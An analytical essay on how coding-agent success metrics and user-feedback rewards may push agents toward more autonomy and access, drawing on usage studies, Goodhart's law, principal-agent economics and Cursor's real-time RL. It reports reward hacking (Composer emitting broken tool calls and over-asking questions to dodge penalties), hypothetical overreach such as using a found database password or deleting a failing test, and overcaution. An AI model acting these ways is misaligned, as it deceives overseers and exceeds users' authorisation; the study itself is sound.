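# How product success metrics push coding agents toward broader autonomy and access

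## What do companies that sell coding agents count as success?

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and uses other tools to carry out a software task. Widely used examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Copilot CLI from GitHub, which Microsoft owns. A programmer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent works on the programmer's project until it has a result to return.

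Companies that sell coding agents judge them by product metrics such as weekly users, tasks finished and code accepted. If those numbers rise when an agent asks its user fewer questions or has access to more systems, a company that tries to raise them may end up training, instructing and configuring its agents to work that way, whether or not anyone there intends it. Testing this causal hypothesis has to begin with what the companies count.

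### How an agent works, and two ways to loosen it

The model in a coding agent only produces text. A surrounding program, called a harness, acts on that text. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model returns a tool call, a short structured instruction such as to open a certain file or run a certain command. The harness carries out the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next call. This loop continues until the model writes a final answer, the user interrupts, or the harness reaches a limit. The harness can also pause before any call to show a permission prompt, a request that the user approve that one action.

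Coding agents and chatbots are not sharply distinct. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's Codex, found that 60.3% of Codex turns in one week of June 2026 called at least one outside tool, as did 21.9% of ChatGPT turns.

An agent's autonomy and its access are easy to confuse. Autonomy is how much the agent does without a person approving, answering or correcting it. Access is the set of files, commands, networks, credentials and outside services it can reach.

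Suppose a test in a web shop's code fails because a discount comes out one cent too low. In a cautious setup, the agent can read and edit the project folder and run the tests, but the user must approve each edit and command, which might mean a dozen prompts. If the prompts are turned off and the agent is still confined to the folder, it can edit and retest until the test passes, then report back. It has more autonomy but the same access. If the prompts stay on and the agent gets a password to the shop's live database to look up how past orders were rounded, its access grows but its autonomy doesn't, since the user still approves each query. With both changes, the agent could alter real customer records while trying to make the test pass, without anyone watching.

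OpenAI draws much the same distinction when it advises business customers. According to its *Enterprise signals*, a recurring publication of usage data, leading firms set rules for what information agents can access and, separately, for when they can take actions. It also lists context, tools and persistence as the three things an agent needs to complete meaningful work. OpenAI therefore presents much of an agent's access, and some of its autonomy, as necessary for the product to be useful at all. This is reasonable, since an agent must be able to run a test to fix it.

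### Users, tokens and benchmark scores

Sellers publicize weekly users most prominently. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported that Codex had more than 5 million at the start of June 2026, about a fifth of them knowledge workers rather than developers. *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, put the figure at 20 million by late August. The two figures may not measure the same thing. In July OpenAI began to announce a joint total for Codex and ChatGPT Work, its newer agent for office tasks, and 字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) complained that the company did not explain what made a user "active". Outsiders cannot tell how much of the increase came from new Codex users and how much from ChatGPT users who had tried a new feature.

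A second measure is output tokens, the word fragments a model writes. OpenAI ranks its enterprise customers each month by output tokens per active user. In June 2026, firms in the top tenth produced 8.3 times as many as firms in the middle tenth, up from 2.6 times in January. OpenAI concedes that tokens are "an imperfect measure of business value" but defends them as a proxy for how much work employees ask AI to take on. However, an agent also produces tokens when it repeats steps without making progress.

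Investors also look at coding benchmark scores, which measure the share of a fixed set of programming problems that an agent solves. PitchBook (2026), a data firm for investors, cited SWE-bench Pro as a sign of Anthropic's competitive strength because Claude Opus 4.8 solved 69.2% of the tasks, compared with 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Newer models have since replaced both. PitchBook added that Anthropic's lasting advantage was Claude Code rather than its benchmark score, because of the product's revenue and its place in customers' working routines.

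### The size of delegated work

Johnston and colleagues measure both the number of Codex users and the share of output tokens that Codex produces. They compare individual users on personal plans, organisational users on business plans, and OpenAI's own staff, who have no usage limits. Weekly active users of Codex grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. On 11 June, Codex produced 16.5% of all output tokens across Codex and ChatGPT for individuals, 63.3% for organisations and 99.8% for OpenAI staff. Fewer than 1% of individual users had opened Codex in the preceding four weeks, so a small group accounted for about a sixth of all the tokens individuals generated.

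A smaller model, gpt-5-mini, read the text of Codex conversations and estimated how many minutes of hands-on work an experienced human would need to do each task without AI. It was told to ignore waiting time, approvals and the agent's own running time. The sample was 0.1% of individual accounts, drawn at random from those whose owners let OpenAI train on their data. The share of active users in the sample who sent at least one request estimated at an hour or more of human work rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% in May 2026. For requests estimated at eight hours or more, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

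These estimates are rough. In a check on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, the model's estimates correlated at 0.65 with the times of the fastest human solvers and at 0.69 with the site's difficulty ratings. But Codeforces problems are self-contained puzzles, so these correlations are weak evidence that the model can tell a five-hour job from a ten-hour one in a messy commercial codebase. The measure also counts anyone who crosses the threshold once in a month, so it will rise if people simply send more requests. It is based on what users asked for, not on whether Codex finished the job. These flaws are unlikely to explain all of the twelvefold rise, but the exact multiple deserves little weight.

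The study also tracks how long agents run and how many run at once. The median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours on 11 June, while employees at the 99th percentile reached about 71 hours a day by running several agents in parallel. Roughly two thirds of users outside the company never ran two agents at once. The study suggests that counts of users and messages may become less informative, and that future work may need to track task complexity, running time, reuse of workflows, parallel use and production output. All five tend to rise as people delegate more, and none measures whether the agent kept to what the user had asked for.

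The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* correctly objects that every figure comes from the company that sells the product and that no third party has verified any of them. The outside researchers, including the two academics among the lead authors, worked as paid contractors. The article also complains that the study ignores whether OpenAI encourages its staff to use Codex. This is less fair, because Johnston and colleagues mention training sessions and a company-wide push during the months when most departments switched, and they warn that OpenAI is not a typical workplace.

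### Merged pull requests and retention

A pull request is a code change that a developer proposes for review. Merging adds the change to the project, so counting merged pull requests, unlike counting tokens, measures work that somebody accepted.

The largest recent study of coding agents' effect on merged pull requests is Microsoft's *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026). It followed tens of thousands of the company's engineers between January and April 2026, as Claude Code and Copilot CLI spread among them. Its main estimate covers engineers who used either tool in the week of 5 January and were already merging code regularly. The study used the output of colleagues who never used the tools to model how many pull requests this group would have merged without them. The adopters merged 24.0% more than the model predicted (95% interval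 14.5% to 33.7%), and the gain was still present in March and April.

A placebo check that assumed the rollout had happened in October 2025 found essentially no effect, which supports the result. But engineers chose whether to adopt the tools. Many adopters may have been on teams with a product to ship that spring and would have merged more anyway, and the method cannot fully exclude that. A second analysis compared weeks in which the same engineer used the tools more or less. Output was 15.0% higher in weeks with three days of use than in weeks with none, and 50.1% higher in weeks with five or more. The paper reports this only as an association, since people may use an agent most in the weeks when their tasks are easy.

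Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that a merged request "is not the same as the value it delivers". Counting merged requests favors small, frequent ones, since an engineer who splits one change into three requests adds three to the count instead of one. The count may also miss quality problems such as needless complexity. They disclose that they work for a company that sells AI tools and owns the maker of one of the two products.

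Companies can also use pull requests to market their agents against rivals, but the ranking depends on whether they count merged requests or measure the share that gets merged. At Microsoft, engineers merged 24.9% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot CLI and 11.4% more in weeks when they used Claude Code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compares the share of each agent's pull requests that were merged, and Claude ranks above Copilot, Cursor and Devin. The settings differ, and the Microsoft researchers suspect that their engineers used the two tools for different kinds of work.

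Retention, the share of users who come back after a set time, depends just as much on how it is defined. The Microsoft study counts an engineer as retained after use on at least 5 of the first 14 days. Engineers who had created two or more pull requests a week before the rollout had 31% higher odds of being retained than those who had created none. Sellers therefore have the most reason to please engineers who produce a lot of code, and these engineers have the most approval prompts to click through.

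### What customers pay for

Sellers charge for coding agents in two ways. With a subscription, the customer pays a flat monthly fee and the seller caps how much the agent may do. With usage pricing, the customer pays for the tokens the model reads and writes, so every extra step the agent takes adds to the bill.

The best public evidence on the balance between them comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus that the company filed on 26 October 2026 ahead of a stock market listing. In the first half of the year usage-based sales brought in $13.06 billion and subscriptions $3.22 billion, as the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* reports from the filing. Business users of Claude who did not use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average in the third quarter. The top 5% of those who did use it spent about 20 times as much. (That sets the heaviest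 users of one group against the average of another, so the gap between two ordinary users must be a good deal smaller.)

The prospectus gives no daily or monthly user numbers. It reports net revenue retention of about 900%, excluding individual subscribers, which means roughly that customers from a year earlier now spend nine times as much. By this measure, a customer who stays but delegates no more than last year contributes no growth. Anthropic's "run-rate revenue" also depends heavily on recent use. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes a Reuters Breakingviews account of the formula: the last 28 days of usage-based sales times 13, plus monthly subscriptions times 12.

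An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* says that as customers deploy more agents that complete more steps, tokens per task increase, and the added cost to the customer goes to Anthropic. But Anthropic's prospectus also advertises that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Claude Opus 5, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described corporate resistance to AI bills as a particular danger for a company so dependent on business customers. Cheaper tasks can still raise revenue if customers delegate many more of them. The evidence therefore best fits an incentive to widen the range of work people delegate, rather than simply to use more tokens per task, which would be a by-product.

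Flat subscriptions should give sellers a reason to limit agent work, since extra work uses the seller's computing power and brings in no extra money. In July 2026 competition outweighed that reason, and both OpenAI and Anthropic gave away agent work to win or keep users. 字母榜 describes how OpenAI reset its customers' usage limits at successive user milestones and suspended a five-hour cap on paid plans. Within hours of OpenAI's announcement of 7 million users, Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50%, according to 董 in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*.

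### What OpenAI hires data scientists to measure

Companies choose which figures to publish, but their job advertisements show some of what they ask staff to track. Product teams commonly pick a "north-star" metric, the main number they try to raise, and add guardrail metrics, which they monitor to check that raising the main number doesn't damage something else.

OpenAI's job listing *Data Scientist, Platform and B2B Products* is for a role covering the company's programming interfaces and its agent products for businesses. The hire will define north-star metrics for activation (getting a new customer to start using the product), retention and growth, "as well as latency/cost guardrails for new features and models", where latency is the delay before the system responds. The listing mentions measuring safety only in the qualifications, where OpenAI asks for experience with metrics "including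 reliability/latency/cost and safety".

OpenAI's job advertisement for its coding agent, *Data Scientist, Codex*, has a longer list of metrics: how often users accept suggestions, edit distance (how much they change the code afterwards), whether the code compiles and passes tests, task completion, latency and "session productivity". The new hire will also design A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of the product and compare the metrics. The introduction mentions helping engineers ship code "safely and at scale", but none of the listed metrics covers permission prompts, how much the agent can access, or actions the user had not authorised.

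These two job advertisements show that OpenAI wants the people who run experiments on Codex to look at acceptance, completion and speed. This is thin evidence from one company. Job advertisements may not list everything the company checks before a launch, and a security or safety team may well be responsible for the measures they leave out.

Outsiders can see little of how companies use those numbers. Both advertisements mention internal dashboards, which the public does not see. OpenAI and its competitors generally do not publish the full criteria that a new model or default setting must meet before launch, or say which they prioritize when retention and complaints about unwanted actions rise together. CNBC obtained some internal OpenAI data in the summer of 2026. According to 虎嗅网's account of the data, the company's coding and work agents had about 20 million weekly users. The data also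 showed how fast its enterprise revenue was growing.

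## Why would counting finished tasks favour an agent that asks less and reaches further?

The metrics in OpenAI's job advertisements do not include actions the user had not authorised. Leaving them out does harm only if raising the listed metrics tends to make such actions more common or more serious. Economists and computer scientists have studied when improving what is measured worsens what is not, but coding agents only partly fit their assumptions.

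### Goodhart's law

A count of finished tasks is a proxy for something a company cares about but can't easily measure, which is roughly whether the agent did correct work that the user wanted, without overreach. An agent overreaches when it goes beyond what the user asked for or authorised in order to finish the task.

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy, warned that a pattern seen in past data "will tend to collapse" once a government uses it to steer the economy. People now usually say, more simply, that once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

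The mildest problem with a proxy is noise. If a score equals true quality plus random error, luck probably contributed to the highest score, so the company gets a good version of the agent but not quite as good as it looks. A more serious problem arises when a company pushes the proxy into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. While users approved every command, a finished task was fair evidence that nothing unwanted had happened along the way. With the prompts off, it is much weaker evidence. A teacher could also raise a measure directly by altering grades, and a coding agent could do so by deleting a failing test. Finally, a measure may reward people whose aims differ from those of whoever set it. In the standard example, which may be untrue, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras until people started breeding them.

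The damage from optimizing a proxy depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, Goodhart's law is very weak. If extreme errors are common enough (the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores. Counting finished tasks may well produce such extreme errors, because the count is about right for most tasks and badly wrong for the rare one in which the agent finishes the job but wipes a database on the way. But this is a guess about how the errors are distributed, which the model does not determine.

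### A worker paid for one of two duties

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) consider an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics expected would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Similarly, a factory worker paid by the piece may make more pieces of worse quality, or neglect the machines.

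In the model, the worker divides effort among tasks. The burden of working depends only on total effort, so more effort on one task makes effort on the others more burdensome. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a bonus proportional to measured performance. The worker doesn't dislike all work, and even without a bonus will put in a certain number of hours and divide them as the employer asks.

A homeowner who hires a builder can measure whether the job ends on time but not the builder's attention to detail, and a job done without attention to detail is worth nothing, even if it is on time. If the homeowner pays any bonus for punctuality, the builder earns more for time spent on speed but not for time spent on detail, so the builder neglects detail entirely and the job is worthless. On a fixed wage, builders work the hours they would work without a bonus and divide them between speed and detail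 as asked. The best contract in this model therefore contains no bonus, even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

The result is this stark because the two duties compete for the same hours and the unmeasured one is essential. If doing one duty makes the other easier, Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula gives a larger bonus for the measured duty. Coding agents have duties of both kinds. Reading the existing code before editing it helps the agent finish and avoid damage. Checking whether the user meant a particular password to be used for this job takes time and rarely helps the agent finish.

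Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that an employer can restrict what a worker does instead of rewarding better conduct, and they expect restrictions where performance is hard to measure. The equivalent for a coding agent is to confine it to the project folder, which makes counting finished tasks much less risky.

A language model earns no wage and has no desire for leisure, so only the structure of the argument carries over. In reinforcement learning, developers train a model to raise a score called the reward, which takes the place of the bonus. Wang and Huang (2026) adapt the argument in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They assume that the agent has a limited amount of computation and behaves as though it gave each aspect of quality a weight. For an aspect that the developers evaluate, this weight is a mixture of the reward's weight and the one the developers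 intend, while for an aspect they don't evaluate, it is only a fraction of the intended weight. The agent will therefore devote less computation to unevaluated aspects than the developers would want.

Wang and Huang then consider what happens when an agent gets more tools, which is one way to broaden its access. Each tool adds at least one thing to check, such as whether the agent used it correctly. Each pair of tools that interacts adds at least one more, such as whether the agent passed one tool's output properly to the other. If every pair interacts, five tools give at least 15 things to check and 20 tools give at least 210. A team that can check two things per tool covers at most two thirds of them with five tools and less than a fifth with 20. They prove that coverage falls toward zero as the number of tools grows if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of that number.

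Wang and Huang's proof assumes that checking each aspect takes at least some fixed amount of resources, which seems too strict. One broad check, such as whether any file outside the project changed, can cover many combinations of tools. They also conclude that the distortion grows as coverage falls, but their main proposition shows only that the agent neglects what nobody evaluates, not that the neglect gets worse as more goes unevaluated.

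### Proxies that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which an incomplete target must leave people worse off than if they had never set the agent to work. In its model, the world has several attributes, and a person is better off when any of them rises, but limited resources prevent all of them from rising together. A robot steadily increases a proxy measure that includes only some of the attributes. Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot go.

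The first theorem is that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above it, the robot could lower that attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy contains. The second theorem assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor. Under these assumptions, optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually brings the person's welfare below any chosen level.

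At first, a better AI model can finish more tasks just by writing better code, without making anything else worse. The trade-off eventually appears when such gains run out and the agent can finish another task only by skipping a question or using a password that happens to be accessible. The theorem assumes a fixed limit on resources, whereas AI companies release more capable models every few months. Finished tasks could therefore rise for a long time before the trade-off appears.

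Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe ways to avoid this result. If the robot holds every omitted attribute constant, gains on a suitably chosen proxy are real gains. People can also revise the proxy at regular intervals, which works as long as the robot wastes no resources and does not change the world faster than people can react. Companies do revise their metrics, but an agent that runs for hours without checking in gives its user fewer chances to react.

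### The case that agents learn to proceed

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, apply this kind of reasoning directly to agents that use tools. They coin the term "compliance bias" for an incentive to proceed even when the agent lacks the information, evidence or authorisation to do so safely. They trace it to training, benchmarks and product metrics, but support some of these links better than others.

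Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's strongest evidence comes from benchmarks, because anyone can read the scoring rules. In AgentBench's database tasks, the grader compares the final state of a table with the correct state, so an agent that guessed a record's ID scores as well as one that looked it up. In WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, an agent that spends turns on verification may hit the step limit and get no credit. Some graders for web agents give zero both to an agent that stops and to one that leaks the user's credit card details. Wang, Yang and colleagues find in *Position* that coding research is similarly "fixated on autonomous task completion". But a benchmark flaw can also reward inaction. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a finding that an agent returning empty responses scored 38% on τ-bench, ahead of GPT-4o.

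Research on chatbots has found that training on human ratings makes them too ready to agree with users. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian extrapolate from this that such training also makes agents too ready to act. This is plausible, but agreeing with a false statement and running an unauthorised command are different behaviours, and a model could learn one without the other.

The paper offers no company data on product metrics. It argues that an agent that asks more questions will show a lower success rate and take more turns, whether or not the questions were warranted. Its experiment with seven models cannot make up for the missing data, because the baseline prompt told every agent not to delay. Even with that instruction, the two Claude models held back from most actions the user had explicitly approved, which a uniform push toward proceeding would not produce.

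### When guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a simpler version of the argument about answering questions. If a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits its uncertainty. The paper counts SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, among the tests with this right-or-wrong grading.

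The same reasoning applies to an agent that could ask a question. Suppose a user tells a coding agent to clear out the old customer table, and two tables fit the description. Let a correctly finished task be worth 1. A guess succeeds with probability q, a wrong guess costs c, and asking is worth a, which is less than 1 because the question interrupts the user and delays the work. The agent should guess only if

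q − (1 − q)c > a, which is the same as q > (a + c) / (1 + c).

In a benchmark with nobody to answer questions, asking scores nothing (a = 0) and a wrong guess scores no worse than stopping (c = 0), so guessing raises the expected score whenever it has any chance of success. The user may value these outcomes very differently. If asking is worth 0.8 of a finished task and clearing the wrong table does five times as much harm as a finished task does good, the agent should guess only when it is more than about 97% sure.

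Live products fall somewhere between these cases. Users normally answer questions, and the agent can then finish, so asking might be worth 0.8 of a finished task even to a company that counts only finished tasks. With no penalty for wrong guesses, the agent should then guess whenever it is more than 80% confident. That threshold is still too low for this user, but it favours guessing much less than the benchmark does.

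Access works a little differently, because an agent can overreach and still finish the task. The agent fixing the web shop's discount might find a password to the live database in a settings file. If it uses the password and the test passes, no wrong guess comes to light, and the company records a finished task even though nobody authorised the query. More access also lets an agent attempt new tasks and still do all the old ones, so widening access will seldom lower the count.

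Companies don't have to score agents this way. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward for models that state their confidence along with each answer. The reward gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts the square of the gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A wrong answer given with 90% confidence loses 0.81 points, and one given with 10% confidence loses 0.01. The system can then withhold any answer whose confidence falls below a threshold suited to the risk. To do something similar for overreach, a company would have to determine which actions the user had authorised, which is usually harder than checking an answer.

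### Gains are easier to detect than rare harms

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also argue that companies see friction at once, while the harm from an unauthorised action comes later and people tend to blame it on something else. Rare harm is hard to detect in an A/B test even when it is immediate and correctly attributed.

Suppose a company runs a test with the conventional 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates of some outcome under the old and new versions, the number of users it needs in each arm is approximately

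n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The constant is the square of 1.96 + 0.842, the values from the normal distribution that correspond to the chosen false-alarm risk and power.

If a new version asks fewer questions and raises the share of users who complete their task from 60% to 62%, the company needs to test about 9,300 users per arm to detect the improvement. If the same version also doubles the share of users who suffer serious harm, such as lost data, from 1 to 2 in 10,000, the company needs about 235,000 users per arm to detect that, or 25 times as many. With only 9,300 per arm, it should expect about one harmed user with the old version and two with the new. In about four in ten such tests, the more dangerous version would, by chance, show no more cases of harm than the safer one.

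The largest sellers have enough users to run the bigger test. Its two arms together would need less than 3% of the roughly 20 million people who reportedly use OpenAI's coding and work agents each week. If everyone then got the new version, about 2,000 more people would be harmed. Sample size is therefore a better excuse for a start-up than for OpenAI. Recording the harm at all may be the harder problem. Software can log a completed task automatically, but someone has to notice and report that the agent cleared the wrong table.

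### Users can punish overreach

Besides answering an agent's questions, real users reject bad work and cancel subscriptions. Wang and colleagues describe a "clarification spiral" in which an agent starts work on wrong assumptions, the user rejects the result and explains again, and new misunderstandings appear. A company that tracks how often users accept changes, how much they edit them afterwards and whether they come back should see some of this damage in its metrics, which gives it a commercial reason to make the agent ask questions.

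In the formula, such metrics add a penalty for wrong guesses. If users notice and react to one in ten wrong guesses, the company's average loss from each is 0.5, compared with 5 for the user, and the threshold for guessing rises from 80% to about 87%. If users notice and react to all of them, the threshold reaches the 97% that the user would choose.

The restraint therefore depends on users seeing what the agent did, tracing the damage to it, and being willing to leave. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 84% of developers used AI coding tools and nearly half of those distrusted the output. About two thirds reported that half-baked solutions meant more debugging. These complaints should worry sellers, but the people making them kept using the tools.

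Customers will notice if an agent deletes a database table. But if it queries the live database with a password it found and doesn't tell them, they see only a passing test and may come back sooner. Metrics based on users' reactions therefore probably discourage only the overreach that users notice, and may even reward the overreach they don't.

### What would count as evidence

The models show that success metrics could push agents toward broader autonomy and access. Showing that this has happened would require evidence that a metric influenced a company's decision, and that the decision changed what its agents do.

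The strongest evidence would come from a company that trained two copies of a model, one with a product metric in its reward and one without, and compared them. Cursor has used users' reactions to its Composer model in this kind of reward. If the copy trained on the metric asked less or overstepped more, the metric would be the likely cause. If it asked more, that would count against the hypothesis.

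A/B tests of permission prompts or default settings would be nearly as good, if internal records also showed why the company launched the winning version. A test might show that fewer prompts raise retention, and so that the company has an incentive to cut them, but the records would be needed to tell whether the company acted on that incentive.

An instruction telling an agent not to ask questions, or a default that removes prompts, is weaker evidence of a metric's influence. Developers may have made the change because users complained, or because the model had become reliable enough to need less supervision. The metric becomes a more likely explanation if a company changes its target and its agents soon ask less, while a rival that kept its target shows no such shift.

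Codex's weekly users and the share of sampled users delegating very long tasks both rose steeply over roughly the same months. OpenAI's pursuit of such numbers may have contributed to both increases, but a more capable model would have raised both even without it, so the shared rise is the weakest kind of evidence that product metrics push agents toward autonomy.

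## What happens when users' reactions become the training reward?

At most companies, a product metric can change an agent only when people look at the number and decide what to do about it. Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in agent, skips that step for its own coding model, Composer, by turning users' reactions directly into the training reward. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and has since renamed the editor Grok Build, as AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reports.

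### A new version every five hours

Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer. Their method, real-time reinforcement learning, therefore uses real programmers.

Cursor deploys a checkpoint, a saved version of the model, in Auto, the setting that chooses a model for the user. It collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts users' responses to the model's work into rewards, and adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. It then tests the new version, including on its in-house benchmark CursorBench, and deploys it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because the method works best on data from the version being updated.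 With older data, training is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor has not published the reward formula. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Composer 2's research lead, Federico Cassano, says only that the company looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about a particular output.

### What the A/B test measured

Cursor reports that in A/B tests of Composer 1.5, agent edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no sample sizes, margins of error or starting levels. For example, if the changes are relative and 80% of edits persisted before, about 82% did afterwards.

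The first figure appears to be the "Keep Rate", which Heule and Katz describe in *Continually improving our agent harness* as the fraction of the agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. This is a better sign of quality than initial acceptance because it catches code that a user accepts but rewrites the next day. But code can also survive because nobody has looked at it again. The measure also covers only edits, so it omits the commands the agent ran and the files or credentials it used.

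The second figure comes from a language model that reads the user's next message. Moving on to another feature suggests satisfaction, while pasting in an error report suggests dissatisfaction. This method misses users who give up without complaining and damage that users haven't discovered. Latency measures only delay, which an agent can cut by working more efficiently or by skipping a check.

All three metrics could still look good if the agent fixing the web shop's discount queried the live database without telling the user. Cursor can run something close to the ideal experiment by giving randomly chosen users different versions of an agent, but the three published figures don't show how often each version asked questions or what it accessed.

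### Two ways to avoid a bad grade

Jackson and colleagues describe two occasions when Composer learned to exploit the reward, and neither involved reaching further.

Composer has to write a valid tool call to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls. Composer learned to emit broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of training. Training probably made the failures it counted less likely and left broken calls alone, so broken calls became relatively more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

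The second failure bears directly on autonomy. Part of Composer's reward came from its edits, and it learned to put off risky ones by asking clarifying questions, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor wants the model to ask about ambiguous requests, but Jackson and colleagues write that "due to a particular quirk" in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the editing rate fell steeply.

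They do not say what the quirk was, but a small calculation shows how such a thing can happen. Let an edit that the user keeps earn a, let an edit that the user undoes cost b, and let a question earn nothing. If the user will keep the edit with probability p, editing beats asking only when

pa − (1 − p)b > 0, which is the same as p > b / (a + b).

If the reward penalises bad edits but gives no credit for good ones (a = 0), the threshold is 1, so the model does better by asking unless it is certain. The table compares that reward with one that gives a kept edit one point. Both subtract one point for an undone edit.

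| Reward for a kept edit | Action | Easy task (95% chance the user keeps the edit) | Risky task (40% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Edit | −0.05 | −0.60 |
| 0 | Ask | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Edit | +0.90 | −0.20 |
| 1 | Ask | 0 | 0 |

Training under the first reward favours asking a question even on the easy task, while training under the second favours editing on the easy task and asking on the risky one. Cursor caught the problem in practice by monitoring the editing rate, and changed the reward to stabilise that rate.

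Here, a reward built from product metrics made the agent ask more questions, because it penalized bad edits but not needless questions. This is evidence against the simple version of the hypothesis, in which any such reward makes an agent ask less, and it shows that the effect depends on what the reward counts.

Staff saw that the agent was making fewer edits and changed the reward so that it would stop avoiding them. This was reasonable, because an agent that answers every request with a question isn't useful. But an ordinary usage graph reveals a drop in editing, not an agent that oversteps while finishing the job. A company that fixes the problems it sees will therefore probably correct excessive caution more reliably than overreach.

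Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but people trying to get work done complain, which turns each exploit into a kind of bug report. This argument is convincing for broken tool calls and endless questions, which annoy people immediately, but not for overreach that nobody notices.

### Rewards for suggestions that users accept

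Cursor had already used the same technique on Tab, a smaller model that suggests the programmer's next edit. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give an example in which the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. By the formula above, the model should make a suggestion only when the user is more than 25% likely to accept it. The real reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

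The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of opportunities to make a suggestion stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all the improvement came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions. A company that counted only accepted suggestions would have seen almost no change, and a reward with no penalty for rejections would have encouraged the model to make a suggestion at every opportunity.

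Other developers of code completion use similar signals in different ways. At Tencent Cloud, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, train the model to reproduce the code that users ended up with, without using a score. Their system records the text on either side of the cursor, waits until the user starts working elsewhere, and then takes the code between those two pieces of text. A second model trims it to a suitable length. The acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. They call the user's eventual code "irrefutable ground truth", which is too strong because programmers often leave bugs behind. Augment Code, which also sells coding tools, learns from developers' ordinary work without asking them for ratings too, and says the gain was equivalent to doubling the size of its model.

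GitHub's published results include how much suggested code users accept and keep. In *The road to better completions*, a new Copilot model produced 20% more "accepted and retained characters" and a 12% higher acceptance rate. For next-edit suggestions, though, GitHub takes the reward from a large reasoning model that applies written grading criteria. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) also describes teaching restraint with a set of 65,914 examples. In about a fifth of them, the right response is to make no edit.

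These results apply only partly to agents. A completion model proposes text that the user accepts or rejects, so acceptance covers nearly everything the model did. An agent may run fifty commands to produce one edit, and the user's acceptance of that edit provides little information about the commands.

Fewer developers have described training agents this way. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, reports that training on user feedback improved scores on five internal coding-agent benchmarks, including one by 13.3 percentage points. It describes users as the most faithful judges of whether an agent did what they wanted, and as relatively hard to game. Composer's questions are a reason for caution about the second claim, because the formula that converts users' reactions into reward can be flawed even when the reactions are sound.

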